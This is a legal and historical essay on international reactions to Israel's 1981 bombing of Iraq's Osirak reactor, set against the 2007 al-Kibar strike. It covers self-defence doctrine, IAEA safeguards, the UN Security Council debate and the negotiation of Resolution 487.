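# World reactions to the Osirak and al-Kibar reactor strikes

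## The rules on force and on nuclear inspection

On 7 June 1981 Israeli jets destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and within two weeks all fifteen members of the United Nations Security Council voted to condemn the attack. Israeli jets destroyed another reactor, at al-Kibar in eastern Syria, on 6 September 2007, but the Council neither met nor voted on the attack. Lawyers and diplomats compare the two raids because both bear on the disputed question of whether international law allows one state to bomb another's nuclear programme before that programme has produced a weapon.

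### The Charter and the Caroline

The United Nations Charter of 1945 governs both raids, and its rules on force did not change between them. Article 2(4) obliges every member to refrain from "the threat or use of force against the territorial integrity or political independence" of another state. The Charter allows two exceptions. The Security Council may authorise force once it has found a threat to the peace, and Article 51 preserves each state's "inherent right" of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", until the Council has taken the measures needed to restore peace. A state that relies on Article 51 must immediately report its actions to the Council.

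A few lawyers have tried to read the ban narrowly. Anthony D'Amato, an American scholar, argued that the raid on Osirak fell outside Article 2(4) because it took no Iraqi territory and left Iraq politically independent. But the Charter's drafting history and an early judgment of the International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, indicate that the ban covers small operations too, as Ruys (2018) replies in *Israel’s Airstrike Against Iraq’s Osiraq Nuclear Reactor*. Most of the argument about such raids therefore concerns self-defence.

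Article 51 does not specify how imminent a threat must be or how much force a state may use against it. Lawyers usually take those tests from a dispute between Britain and the United States over the steamboat Caroline. In December 1837, rebels against British rule in Canada held Navy Island, in the Niagara River, and the Caroline, an American vessel, carried men and arms to them. On the night of 29 December, a force from the Canadian side crossed to the American shore, set the boat on fire and sent it over Niagara Falls. One American died. Green's *Docking the Caroline* reproduces the letter in which Daniel Webster, the US secretary of state, told Britain it would have to show a necessity of self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

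Webster wrote that Britain would have to prove that warning the people on board would have been useless, that the raiders could not have waited for daylight, and that seizing the boat would not have been enough. The raiders also had to use no more force than the necessity justified. Modern lawyers draw three tests from the letter: necessity (no peaceful means would work), imminence (the attack is so close that no other response is possible) and proportionality (the force does no more than the danger requires). Webster did not believe that Britain could meet his standard. Lord Ashburton, the British envoy, accepted the standard in 1842 and maintained that the raid had met it.

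The formula has weaker historical support than its fame suggests. In *The 'Caroline' Affair in the Evolving International Law of Self-Defense*, a review of a book by the Canadian law professor Craig Forcese, Waxman (2018) points out that the rebels had begun shelling the Canadian shore weeks before the raid. The British were therefore answering an attack already under way, which makes the incident an odd model for using force before an attack. Green adds that states of the time used force on much looser grounds, as Britain did when it bombarded Copenhagen in 1807, and that letters between two governments could hardly bind all the others. Green concludes that the formula is not itself the law of today but remains a very useful guide to it. Governments use it that way, as Britain did in 1981 when it borrowed Webster's words to reject Israel's case.

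### Interception, pre-emption and prevention

The legality of a strike depends largely on how early it comes. Interception means stopping an attack that the enemy has already set in motion, as the US Navy would have done if it had sunk the Japanese carriers on their way to Pearl Harbor in December 1941.

A pre-emptive strike aims to stop an attack that the striking state believes is imminent. The usual example is Israel's attack on the Egyptian air force in June 1967, after Egypt had massed troops on the border and closed the Straits of Tiran. A preventive strike aims to stop a danger that may arise later. Osirak is the standard case, since Israel acknowledged that Iraq could not have had a nuclear weapon before 1985.

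Governments and scholars use "anticipatory", "pre-emptive" and "preventive" inconsistently. Deeks (2015), in *Taming the Doctrine of Pre-Emption*, calls Israel's 1967 attack on Egypt "anticipatory" and keeps "pre-emptive" for strikes against an attack that is likely and near but not yet immediate. The US National Security Strategy of 2002 spoke of pre-emption but claimed a right to act "even if uncertainty remains as to the time and place" of the enemy's attack, which many readers took as a claim to a right of prevention. A government's label for its own strike is therefore a poor guide to the strike's legality, which depends more on how near the enemy's attack was and on the evidence for it.

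### Two readings of Article 51

Anticipatory self-defence is the legal claim that a state may use force in self-defence before anyone has attacked it. Some lawyers reject the claim outright because they read the words "if an armed attack occurs" as a condition for the right of self-defence. Deeks counts the jurists Ian Brownlie, Louis Henkin and Philip Jessup among them and sets out their reasons: a clear rule is harder to abuse than a vague one, states should take a threat to the Security Council before it matures, and if pre-emption were lawful, each side in a crisis could justify striking first because the other might. Ruys broadly agrees with these lawyers but would let a state intercept an attack already in motion, because such an attack has in a sense already occurred.

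The other school argues from the word "inherent" that the Charter preserved a right states already had in 1945, and that this right covered imminent attacks. The Nuremberg and Tokyo war-crimes tribunals cited the Caroline test, and a panel appointed by the UN Secretary-General endorsed the same position in 2004. Successive British governments have also held it, according to a statement quoted in the legal journal JUSTICE. Supporters also make the practical argument that no government able to stop a first strike would wait for it.

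Deeks thinks the strict school is now in the minority. The International Court of Justice has not settled the matter, and its 1986 *Nicaragua* judgment expressly left open whether a state may respond to an imminent attack.

In practice the two schools differ less than their slogans suggest. Wilmshurst (2005) drew up a statement of the law, *Principles of International Law on the Use of Force by States*, after consulting British specialists at Chatham House, a London policy institute. Wilmshurst observes that many strict readers treat an attack as having begun once preparations are far advanced and the enemy has both the intent and the capability to strike. Many in the other school require much the same before they call an attack imminent.

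Both schools reject preventive force. Wilmshurst's text says that it "has no basis in international law" and has a fatal flaw, because if the danger has not yet taken shape at the time of the strike, nobody can judge afterwards whether the strike was lawful. Under the same text, however, imminence depends on more than timing. A state may also consider how grave the threatened attack is, whether the enemy already has the weapons or only components, and whether the attack would come without warning. The test is whether any further delay would leave the state unable to defend itself.

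Some writers would extend that last idea much further. Thomas Oakley, a retired US military lawyer, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Through the Looking Glass, Again* (2026) that necessity should replace imminence as the central question. Oakley would allow force where an adversary has threatened or committed an armed attack or something equivalent, alternatives have failed or are impracticable, and competent intelligence shows that a state must act now. That could include a "last chance" to stop a weapons programme before it is out of reach. The argument suits reactors because bombing one after it starts running may spread radioactive material.

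The intelligence behind a "last chance" strike may be wrong. Deeks quotes Waxman's reply to proposals of this sort, which is that waiting until a specific attack is close forces a government to try other means first and gives the adversary time to reveal its real intentions. The United States and its allies invaded Iraq in 2003 chiefly over suspected weapons of mass destruction, but investigators later found no evidence of stocks. The United States did not claim self-defence then, but a "last chance" test would rest on the same kind of evidence.

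### How practice becomes law

The law on force comes from both treaties and custom. Custom is the reason lawyers study the reactions to a raid as closely as the raid itself. For a customary rule to exist, states must follow a general practice, and they must do so with *opinio juris*, the belief that the law permits or requires what they do. The phrase in the statute of the International Court of Justice is "a general practice accepted as law", which Chachko (2018), in *The Al-Kibar Strike*, applies to the Syrian case. Habit alone is not enough to create a rule; heads of state congratulate one another on their national days, for example, without thinking that the law requires it.

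After a bombing, the evidence of what states believe the law allows is what the attacker claims and how other governments respond. If the attacker invokes a right and other governments reject it, the episode is evidence against that right. A strike the attacker does not publicly acknowledge is much harder to interpret, because other governments have no legal claim to accept or reject. Their silence counts as acquiescence, meaning acceptance of a legal claim, only if the circumstances called for a reaction. Political motives do not disqualify the evidence because, as Green remarks, all state practice has political elements, and excluding it for that reason would leave no customary law.

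### How the Security Council votes

The Council has five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) and ten that the General Assembly elects for two years. A substantive resolution needs nine votes in favour, and any permanent member can defeat it by voting against it, which is called a veto. The Charter does not specify the effect of an abstention, but by long practice a permanent member that abstains does not block a resolution. A party to a dispute must abstain only when the Council is dealing with peaceful settlement, so a permanent member that has bombed another country can still veto sanctions against itself.

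Procedural decisions in the Security Council need nine votes and cannot be vetoed, and the Council treats setting its agenda as procedural. Any UN member may bring a dispute to its attention. So although a threatened veto can explain why a resolution failed or never reached a vote, it cannot by itself explain why the Council held no meeting on the al-Kibar strike in 2007.

The UN Security Council can condemn an attack without punishing the attacker. It can also go further and use its powers under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which include cutting trade, transport and diplomatic ties and, as a last resort, military action. UN members must carry out the Council's decisions. In the General Assembly, each member has one vote and nobody has a veto, but on questions of peace and security the Assembly can only make recommendations.

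### What the Non-Proliferation Treaty allows

A reactor can be used for research, electricity or weapons. Highly enriched uranium fuel can be used in a bomb, and so can the plutonium that a running reactor makes from some of its uranium. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, recognises five nuclear-weapon states, which are also the permanent members of the Security Council. All other parties to the treaty promise not to make or acquire nuclear weapons, and in return they keep the right to peaceful nuclear technology. A research reactor is lawful under the treaty if its owner uses it only for peaceful purposes and accepts inspection. Iraq and Syria had joined the treaty, but Israel had not.

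The ban binds only states that have accepted it. Ruys stresses that general international law does not forbid a country to possess nuclear weapons as such, and that developing them is not the same as threatening an imminent attack. The treaty also gives no member the right to bomb a violator. The usual remedy is through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the inspection body in Vienna, which can report a breach to the Security Council.

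The agency's checks, called safeguards, are meant to detect any diversion of nuclear material to weapons. A government declares what material it has and where it keeps it. Inspectors compare this declaration with what they count and measure on site, and they leave seals and cameras to monitor the material between visits. In 1981 Israel complained that the system had gaps because inspectors gave notice of routine visits, host officials accompanied them, and a government could delay them. The agency answered that it would easily have detected diversion at Osirak.

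Routine inspections covered only what a government had chosen to declare, a larger weakness that neither side addressed. Osirak was a declared reactor under inspection, but Syria never declared al-Kibar. After the Gulf War of 1991, UN inspectors uncovered a covert weapons programme in Iraq. Since 1997 the agency has offered states an additional protocol that gives inspectors wider access, but states are free to decline it.

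### A scale of reactions

A single strike can draw several different reactions. In January 2013, Israeli aircraft reportedly hit a research and arms complex in Syria. Russia's foreign ministry said that the attack, if confirmed, "blatantly violates the UN Charter". Leon Panetta, the US defence secretary, said that his country supported whatever steps kept such weapons from terrorists (Patrick and Reddie, *Israel's Preemptive Strikes on Syria*). Reactions to such strikes fall into five categories.

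| Reaction | What counts |
|---|---|
| Open support | A government publicly welcomes the strike or calls it justified. |
| Silence | A government takes no public position, whatever it says in private. |
| Criticism by individual states | A government objects in its own name, without a vote in any international body. |
| Formal condemnation | An international body, such as the Security Council, the General Assembly or the IAEA's Board of Governors, adopts a resolution against the strike. |
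| Material penalty | The attacker loses something of value, for instance through sanctions, a halt to arms deliveries or compensation that it has to pay. |

In November 1981 the General Assembly voted 109 to 2, with 34 abstentions, to condemn Israel and to ask all states to stop arming it. The vote was a formal condemnation, but a material penalty would begin only when a supplier withheld weapons, which any government can do alone and without a vote. A strike counts as tolerated if it meets neither formal condemnation nor a material penalty, even if individual governments criticised it loudly or it was unlawful.

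## Israel's defence of the 1981 Osirak strike and how states answered it

### The raid

France was building Osirak at Iraq's Tuwaitha research centre under agreements the two countries signed in 1975 and 1976. The design was copied from Osiris, a French research reactor at Saclay. Osirak had a thermal output of 40 megawatts, and a companion reactor, Tamuz-2, had an output of half a megawatt. Both took weapons-grade uranium, enriched to 93 per cent. Sigvard Eklund, the director general of the IAEA, told the UN Security Council that France had sent a first batch of fuel, containing about 12 kilograms of uranium, in June 1980 (*2288th Meeting*, 1981). By June 1981 Osirak was nearly complete, but the fuel had reportedly not been loaded.

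On Sunday 7 June 1981, eight Israeli F-16s and six F-15s flew through Jordanian and Saudi airspace to Tuwaitha and wrecked the $275 million reactor in about two minutes. Ruys puts the number of deaths at four, including a French technician. Uganda's ambassador told the Council that many people had died but gave no figure, while Israel's first announcement denied any harm to foreign experts.

That announcement appears in the UN Security Council's *Letter dated 8 June 1981 from the Permanent Representative of Israel* (1981), where the Israeli government wrote that it felt bound to explain its decision to "enlightened public opinion". No country had openly attacked another's nuclear facilities before. Iraq asked for an urgent meeting and assured the Council that its programme was "exclusively designed for peaceful purposes". The Council met nine times between 12 and 19 June and heard more than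 fifty speakers.

Yehuda Blum, Israel's ambassador and a professor of international law, argued that Iraq wanted the reactor to make bombs that it would aim at Israel. He said that inspections could not prevent this, that diplomacy had failed, and that Israel had to strike before the reactor started running. He concluded that the legal right of self-defence had expanded as weapons became more powerful.

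### What the reactor was for

Israel's announcement described Osirak as a disguised bomb plant. On 19 June Blum supported this claim with a list of questions for Iraq's foreign minister. He asked why Iraq had tried in 1974 to buy a 500-megawatt reactor of a type designed mainly to make plutonium for weapons. He asked why a country with so much oil needed nuclear energy and, if it did, why it had no programme of power stations. He also asked why Iraq had bought equipment for separating plutonium, and why it was stockpiling natural uranium from at least four continents before it had any power reactors.

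One of Blum's better points was about Iraq's choice of fuel. France had developed a less enriched fuel called Caramel, which the original Osiris reactor had used since June 1979. Iraq turned it down and insisted on weapons-grade uranium. In 1980, an international study under IAEA auspices had recommended that reactors use uranium enriched to 20 per cent or less where possible, because such uranium can't readily be made into a bomb.

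Blum also relied on a memorandum that three French scientists had sent to their government in May 1981. It described two routes from Osirak to a bomb. Iraq could divert the enriched fuel, and the scientists thought it already had enough for two weapons. Or it could surround the reactor core with natural uranium. Neutrons from the core would turn some of that uranium into plutonium, which Iraq could separate chemically in shielded laboratory cells that Italy had supplied. The scientists estimated that this would yield enough plutonium for one bomb a year. The plutonium route would work with Caramel fuel too, so switching to Caramel would have blocked only the first route.

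France had built the reactor, so it knew Osirak better than any other government did, but it also had a reputation to protect. At the UN Security Council's *2282nd Meeting* (1981), the French ambassador said that Osirak's sole purpose was research and that the contracts excluded any military use. The ambassador argued that the fuel was no longer suitable for explosives once it had begun to burn in the core. Making plutonium would mean rebuilding the reactor and handling several tons of highly radioactive material, which inspectors would discover at once. The ambassador added that it would be absurd for a government that wanted a bomb to choose Osirak when it could buy centrifuges to enrich uranium or a reactor that ran on natural uranium. Blum's question about 1974 partly answers that last argument, since by Israel's account Iraq had first tried to buy a reactor much better suited to making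 bombs.

Eklund was closer than France to Israel's view of how much plutonium Osirak could produce. He told the UN Security Council that the reactor's own fuel would yield very little, but that a blanket of natural uranium could raise the output to perhaps 8 kilograms a year, which the IAEA counts as one "significant quantity". A French official in Washington had suggested 5 kilograms. With a blanket, Osirak could therefore have produced enough plutonium for a bomb every year or two. These estimates did not show whether Iraq intended to add a blanket or whether anyone would have noticed.

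Uganda objected that Blum's sources showed only what was possible, and that Israel had bombed a research centre on "speculative conjecture". Mexico answered the question about oil by saying that telling an oil producer it had no business developing other sources of energy revived the old caricature of the banana republic. But Iraq did not address Blum's questions about the fuel or the separation equipment in its closing speeches, and France declined to discuss Blum's quotations, which it called incomplete and out of context. The evidence that Iraq wanted at least the option of a bomb was stronger than most speakers acknowledged, but it did not show that Iraq had decided to build one.

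### Whether Iraq would have attacked Israel

Israel also had to show that it would be the target. Iraq had fought Israel in 1948, 1967 and 1973, had refused to sign an armistice, and still considered itself at war. President Ronald Reagan conceded that this history gave Israel "reason for concern". Israel's announcement also attributed to Saddam Hussein, Iraq's president, a statement that Iraq was building the reactor for use against Israel, but Ruys notes that Israel had taken the statement out of context.

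At the UN Security Council's *2283rd Meeting* (1981), Ireland said Israel was assuming that Iraq would secretly build a bomb within three to five years, despite evidence to the contrary, and would then use it. Ireland thought many people would find the second assumption improbable, because a bomb dropped on Israel would also kill Arabs in the West Bank, Jordan and Lebanon, and Iraq would have to face the consequences.

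Ruys makes the same point more generally, arguing that governments usually want nuclear weapons to deter attacks and gain political weight, because any ruler knows that using them first would make the country a pariah and probably bring massive retaliation. This reasoning cannot rule out a reckless ruler, which is what Israel feared, but it shows how much of Israel's case depended on predicting what Saddam Hussein would decide several years later, with a weapon that did not yet exist.

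### Whether inspectors would have noticed

Iraq had accepted safeguards on all its nuclear activities, so Israel had to explain why those safeguards would fail. Much of Blum's criticism came from the French scientists' memorandum. Iraq could reject any inspector the agency proposed, and Blum told the UN Security Council that only Soviet and Hungarian inspectors had visited since 1976. A reactor of Osirak's size received three or four visits a year, and in practice even surprise inspections came with a few days' notice. In November 1980, early in its war with Iran, Iraq had told the agency that inspectors could not come to Baghdad for the time being. Blum also warned that a secret separation plant would escape inspection.

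Blum then read out part of a *Washington Post* article, which said that a state did not violate the Non-Proliferation Treaty until it diverted nuclear material. It might do that only days before putting the material into a bomb, so inspectors who came a few times a year could find out too late.

Eklund explained how the agency would detect each kind of cheating. Inspectors counted the fuel elements on arrival, identified them so that nobody could substitute dummies, and kept track of them. Anyone who looked at the core would see a blanket of natural uranium around it. Inspectors had checked the French fuel when it arrived and again in January 1981, and none was missing. Israel had also claimed to have destroyed a secret laboratory under the reactor, which it first said was 40 metres down and later said was four. Eklund replied that inspectors knew this vault well. It held the machinery that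 moved the control rods, and a thick concrete slab lined with steel shielded it from the reactor's radiation, so nobody could have made plutonium there.

These answers dealt better with the present than with the later years that worried Israel. Osirak had never run, so by June 1981 it had produced no plutonium to hide, and the agency had accounted for the uranium. Eklund did not address secret plants. He told the UN Security Council that safeguards covered about 98 per cent of the facilities known to the agency outside the five recognised nuclear powers. On the day of the vote, *The New York Times* quoted an unnamed source at the agency in Vienna who thought many people there believed Iraq probably wanted nuclear weapons.

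Most governments defended the safeguards system in general terms. Britain shared Eklund's view that Israel had in effect attacked the safeguards themselves. Ireland admitted that the system was not foolproof and was willing to see it strengthened, but found it harder to accept a challenge made by bombing, and by a country that had stayed outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors found Iraq's covert weapons programme, and some scholars thought this had vindicated Israel. The discovery supported Blum's warning about undeclared plants, but it does not settle what Iraq had planned for Osirak in 1981, since a government may start a secret programme because its open one was bombed. According to Ruys, other scholars suggest that the raid strengthened Arab states' nuclear ambitions.

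### Whether diplomacy had failed

Israel said that its "public and diplomatic efforts" had gone unheeded, including its calls for a zone free of nuclear weapons in the Middle East, which it proposed again on 15 June, eight days after the raid. Uganda's ambassador compared Israel to an armed bandit who takes a courtroom hostage and then lectures everyone on obeying the law. The ambassador was alluding to Israel's own reactor at Dimona, in the Negev desert. International inspectors could not enter it, and Uganda accused Israel of making nuclear weapons there.

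Other governments pointed to steps Israel had not taken. Japan told the UN Security Council that Israel should have submitted its suspicions to the IAEA. Sierra Leone thought Israel should have brought its evidence to the Council, on the grounds that a state may defend itself only to the extent that a higher authority cannot protect it. It is unclear whether either body would have acted. Matt Nydell, an American lawyer who wrote about the raid soon afterwards, thought Israel could not reasonably have expected to stop an Iraqi bomb by peaceful means.

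Jeane Kirkpatrick, the American ambassador, voted for the resolution and then told the UN Security Council that Israel had violated the Charter because it "failed to exhaust peaceful means". This was the only basis for the American legal judgement. Kirkpatrick had earlier quoted Reagan's remark that Israel "might have sincerely believed it was a defensive move". The American legal reasoning left open the possibility that a state that had exhausted peaceful means could lawfully bomb a reactor, even if no attack was imminent. Kirkpatrick did not claim that such a right existed.

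The Soviet delegate thought Kirkpatrick's speech sounded more like a justification of Israel than a condemnation. She had denied that the United States encouraged the raid or knew of it beforehand. In reply, the Soviet delegate cited a *Washington Post* report that Israel, while considering the attack, had asked for and received American help in estimating how much damage 2,000-pound bombs would do to a nuclear plant.

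### The deadline for bombing

Israel said it bombed Osirak before the reactor was running, or "hot", because bombing it later could scatter radioactive waste from its fuel over Baghdad. Its announcement predicted that a later strike would cause "massive, radioactive, lethal fallout" and harm tens of thousands of residents. Israel also said it had chosen a Sunday to spare the foreign experts at the site, and Ireland acknowledged in the Security Council that Israel had tried to limit casualties.

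In an early study that Ruys cites, the legal scholar Georges Fischer found that experts disagreed about how great the danger to Baghdad would have been. Even if Israel was right about the danger, the argument explains only why a government that had decided to bomb would do so early. The deadline was set by the reactor's start-up date, and no one showed that Iraq planned an attack on that or any other date. Israel thought that Iraq could not have a weapon before 1985. Until then, inspectors could have kept visiting and France could have stopped supplying fuel. Israel trusted neither the inspectors nor France, so in its view waiting meant giving up the only remedy it believed in.

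### Self-defence in the nuclear age

Blum claimed that Israel had exercised its "inherent and natural right" of self-defence under general international law and Article 51. Several governments had already concluded that the raid failed the Caroline test. Blum told the UN Security Council on 19 June that it was absurd to apply a rule from a nineteenth-century border incident to a state facing nuclear destruction. He said the concept of self-defence had not changed, but its scope had "broadened with the advance of man's ability to wreak havoc". In the General Assembly that November, Israel argued that governments should also read the words "armed attack" in light of the speed and power of modern weapons.

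Blum quoted lawyers to support Israel's case. Humphrey Waldock, then president of the International Court of Justice, had called it "a travesty" of the Charter's purposes to make a state wait for a "first and perhaps fatal blow". Stephen Schwebel, newly elected to the same court, had written that a total ban on anticipatory self-defence did not fit an age of missiles. Myres McDougal, of Yale Law School, thought the Charter should not turn threatened states into "sitting ducks".

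An Iraqi delegate then read out Waldock's passage in full. In the sentences Blum had omitted, Waldock wrote that a threatened state has an "imperative duty" to go to the United Nations. It may strike first only if the UN's action is obstructed, delayed or inadequate and the attack has become "manifestly imminent", and Waldock defined imminence by "the strict doctrine of the *Caroline*". The most impressive authority Israel cited had therefore endorsed the test that Blum called absurd. Schwebel and McDougal opposed a rule that would make states wait whatever the circumstances, but the lines quoted from them do not go so far as to support a right to destroy a reactor years before it could contribute to a weapon.

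Governments that accepted some form of anticipatory self-defence answered that no attack was imminent. Britain's ambassador told the UN Security Council on 15 June that there had been no "instant or overwhelming necessity". Uganda pointed out that Israel's prime minister, Begin, and its air force commander had both spoken of months of planning and rehearsal. A government that rehearses for months has had ample time to deliberate, although planning alone proves little, since armies prepare for many attacks they never make. Uganda also recalled that the Nuremberg tribunal had applied the Caroline rule in rejecting Germany's claim that it invaded Norway in 1940 in self-defence.

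In 1951, Israel had argued before the UN Security Council that a plea of self-defence fails unless an armed attack has taken place or is imminent. Sierra Leone cited that argument against Israel in the Council in 1981. On 16 June, Niger's representative told the Council that Israel's reliance on Article 51 was misleading and that the raid was plain aggression.

Other governments read Article 51 more strictly and rejected Israel's claim of self-defence because there had been no armed attack. Mexico told the UN Security Council that nobody could invoke self-defence without one. It added that the Charter had abolished the old doctrine of preventive war, which had let powerful states decide for themselves what threatened them. China called Israel's reasoning "gangster logic" in the Council, and in November it told the General Assembly that the Charter was "precise and clear" that self-defence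 requires an armed attack.

Uganda combined both lines of argument and also complained that Israel had not met Article 51's requirement to report the raid promptly. That complaint was weak, because Israel's letter to the Council is dated the day after the raid. On the main point, however, combining the arguments worked well enough, because a government could reject this strike without deciding whether states may ever strike first.

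### The Begin doctrine

Israel declared that it would not let an enemy develop weapons of mass destruction for use against its people, and it claimed the right to carry out similar strikes in future. Commentators later named this policy the Begin doctrine, after Menachem Begin. Under the doctrine, Israel would destroy a hostile state's weapons programme before it produced a weapon, and Israel alone would decide when to strike. Mongolia told the UN Security Council that Israel had also threatened to destroy any reactor Iraq built to replace Osirak.

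Ireland gave the fullest reply. It called the raid the first strike of the nuclear age with the declared aim of stopping another country from developing nuclear weapons. It said that in at least three earlier cases a state must have been strongly tempted to attack a rival that was about to acquire such weapons, but had resisted. Ireland argued that Israel's definition of self-defence would cover "all possible future dangers, subjectively assessed", and that any state with a strong enough air force could use it to justify attacking any government it distrusted or merely disliked.

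Ireland then asked whether the same principle allowed Iraq to bomb Israel, since many people believed that Israel already had nuclear weapons. A head of government had made that argument publicly in the previous few days, and Ireland found it hard to refute "in terms of strict logic". Israel would presumably have answered that Iraq threatened to destroy it and that it made no such threat against Iraq. That is a real difference, but each state would again judge it for itself. Spain warned the UN Security Council that such attacks on Israel would start a war of incalculable size, and said that the Charter let no state make itself "judge, party and policeman" over another.

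States raised the objection again in the General Assembly. The European Community refused to stretch Article 51 to cover a strike on another state's alleged weapons programme, citing the "obvious dangers" of doing so. Sweden thought Israel's interpretation could extend self-defence almost without limit. According to Ruys, governments from every region rejected Israel's claim of preventive self-defence.

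Some people suspected that some governments were condemning the raid in public while welcoming it in private, a suggestion that both Ireland and Britain mentioned. Britain's ambassador replied that Britain had felt no relief at the raid and did not believe that Iraq could make material for weapons. Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher had told Parliament that she would have condemned a similar attack on Israel just as completely. Other governments may have been more pleased than they admitted, but private relief is weak evidence of *opinio juris*, and only Israel's government supported the raid in public.

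### The scholars' alternatives

Lawyers were almost as hostile as governments. Even D'Amato, who thought the raid lawful, described international scholars as "nearly unanimous" that it was not. D'Amato also rejected Israel's plea of self-defence and relied instead on the narrow reading of Article 2(4), under which it forbids only attacks on a state's territory or independence. But as Uganda reminded the UN Security Council, the article also forbids force used "in any other manner inconsistent with the purposes of the United Nations". D'Amato would therefore also have to show that the bombing was consistent with those purposes, and the Council thought it was not.

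Yoram Dinstein, an Israeli authority on the law of war, defended the raid on different grounds. He argued that because Iraq and Israel had technically been at war since 1948, the raid was one more operation in a continuing conflict and needed no new justification. If that were right, Israel would not have had to show that an Iraqi attack was imminent, because a state at war does not need to wait for each new attack.

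Ruys rejects this argument too. The Charter does not recognise a "state of war", and two countries that are not fighting remain bound by Article 2(4) even if they have never made peace. The UN had long judged the actions of Israel and the Arab states by the Charter. Israel itself did not claim that the war suspended Article 2(4). Blum cited the war as evidence of Iraq's hostility and based his legal case on self-defence.

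States had objected in the UN Security Council to the idea that a continuing state of war justified the strike. Mexico said that a supposed state of war could not excuse an attack, since the Charter's ban on force was categorical. Lebanon questioned the importance that Israel gave to Iraq's refusal to sign an armistice in 1949. Its ambassador said that Lebanon had signed one and Israeli attacks had continued anyway. The ambassador also asked whether Saudi Arabia, whose airspace the jets had crossed, could be next because speakers at a conference there had talked of holy war. Dinstein's theory would permanently allow any two states that had fought a war without signing a peace treaty to bomb each other, and many states are in that position.

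Neil Kaplan came closest to accepting Israel's own case. In a 1982 article, Kaplan admitted that no surprise nuclear attack was imminent, but argued that Israel could plausibly have believed that Iraq was using Osirak to make weapons and intended to use them. Because a nuclear attack could have destroyed Israel, Kaplan thought that the gravity of the danger made up for its lack of imminence, and that a raid confined to the reactor was a proportionate response.

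Writing in the same year, W. Thomas Mallison and Sally Mallison disputed the facts that an argument like Kaplan's depends on. Only Israel claimed that the reactor had a military purpose, and the Mallisons found that the claim rested on unverified assumptions and inaccurate or misleading statements. They also thought that Israel had neglected peaceful procedures, and that the long planning of the raid was a further sign that no threat was imminent.

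Nydell's analysis is a better test of Kaplan's because Nydell accepted most of Israel's factual claims. Nydell agreed that Israel credibly believed Iraq was seeking a bomb and had the material and knowledge to make one, and that Iraq was openly committed to Israel's destruction. Nydell still considered the raid unlawful, because no attack was imminent and Israel acted to keep Iraq from gaining political and military power in the future. Kaplan's argument therefore requires a change in the law as well as a generous view of the evidence. If the gravity of a threat can replace its imminence, an enemy's new nuclear programme is always a possible target from the start, because nuclear weapons are always a grave threat.

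Ruys finds that Israel's poor evidence and the IAEA's vouching for Iraq only partly explain why governments condemned Israel, because Israel openly proposed a wider right of self-defence for the nuclear age and many governments rejected that right as well as the evidence. The Council debate did not settle whether a state may strike first against an imminent attack. Britain and Sierra Leone implied that it may, while China and Mexico insisted that an armed attack must come first. Others had no reason to take a position, since nobody had shown that Iraq was about to attack.

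## What the condemnation of 1981 demanded and what it cost Israel

### The seven clauses of Resolution 487

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 487 (1981)* condemned the raid in seven short clauses. Its preamble quotes Article 2(4) of the UN Charter and notes that Iraq had accepted inspection, whereas Israel had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

In the first clause, the Council strongly condemned the attack as a "clear violation" of the Charter and of accepted standards of behaviour between states. It gave no reasons and did not mention Article 51. Lawful self-defence would not have violated the Charter, so the Council implicitly rejected Israel's claim of self-defence, and Uganda cited that rejection as one of its reasons for voting in favour. China and Britain disagreed about how to read Article 51, but both could vote for the text because it left out the reasons.

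In the second clause, the Council responded to the Begin doctrine by calling upon Israel "to refrain in the future from any such acts or threats thereof". Because the clause covered threats, it applied to Israel's announcement that it would bomb again as well as to another raid.

The third clause described the attack as a serious threat to the whole safeguards system. A government that admits inspectors gives up some secrecy and expects other governments to trust the inspectors' findings. If a clean record does not protect a reactor from bombing, governments have less reason to let inspectors in. The fourth clause recognised the right of Iraq and all other states, "especially the developing countries", to peaceful nuclear programmes consistent with preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. The Council thereby sided with Mexico on why an oil producer would want a reactor.

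In the fifth clause the Council called on Israel "urgently to place its nuclear facilities under IAEA safeguards". This would have been a bigger concession than anything else the text demanded of Israel, because it would have opened Dimona to inspectors. Blum correctly objected that some members of the Council, including permanent members, were not bound by the Non-Proliferation Treaty themselves. France and China did not join until 1992.

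In the sixth clause, the Council said that Iraq was "entitled to appropriate redress for the destruction it has suffered" and noted that Israel had acknowledged responsibility. The Council set no sum or deadline and appointed nobody to assess the damage. In the seventh clause, it asked the Secretary-General to keep it informed.

The resolution contained no sanctions. To impose them, the Council must first find, under Chapter VII of the Charter, that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. The preamble mentions a "danger to international peace and security", which is close to that language but is not a formal finding. The text does not cite Chapter VII or call the raid aggression, and no clause uses the verbs "decides" or "demands". Israel could therefore ignore the resolution without triggering any further step, and Blum told the Council that Israel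 would treat it "with the respect it deserves".

### How Washington and Baghdad agreed on a text

Iraq had wanted much more, and its foreign minister, Saadoun Hammadi, at first demanded mandatory sanctions, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *US, Iraq agree on A-raid resolve* (1981). Iraq pushed a draft with both military and economic measures, which the United States was expected to veto. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Security Council Seeking Consensus Statement on Israeli Raid* reports that France started the search for a milder text.

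On 12 June, the day the Council first met on the raid, President Reagan had already approved a plan by his secretary of state, Alexander Haig. *U.S. Strategy for UN Security Council Meeting on the Israeli Raid*, a memorandum to Reagan from Stoessel (1981), proposed that Washington condemn Israel harshly but "draw the line on punishment". Kirkpatrick later gave the Council a public version of this policy, saying that her government would approve nothing that harmed Israel's basic interests or was "unfairly punitive".

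Kirkpatrick and Hammadi then negotiated directly, meeting twice in two days in the office of UN Secretary-General Kurt Waldheim, who sat in. The second meeting, on 18 June, lasted about 90 minutes and produced the compromise, as the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Security Council Expected to Vote Unanimously on Resolution Condemning Israel* reported that day. The text resembled one that the member states of the Islamic Conference had approved and that Hammadi had read to the Council two days earlier. Iraq kept the finding of a clear violation, the call for inspections in Israel and the reference to redress, but gave up sanctions.

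Iraq's acceptance of the compromise made it hard for other governments to press for stronger measures. Uganda wanted the Council to invoke Chapter VII and call the raid aggression, but voted for the compromise partly because Iraq had accepted it. East Germany described the measures as the minimum necessary, and Tunisia complained that they fell far short of what such an act deserved.

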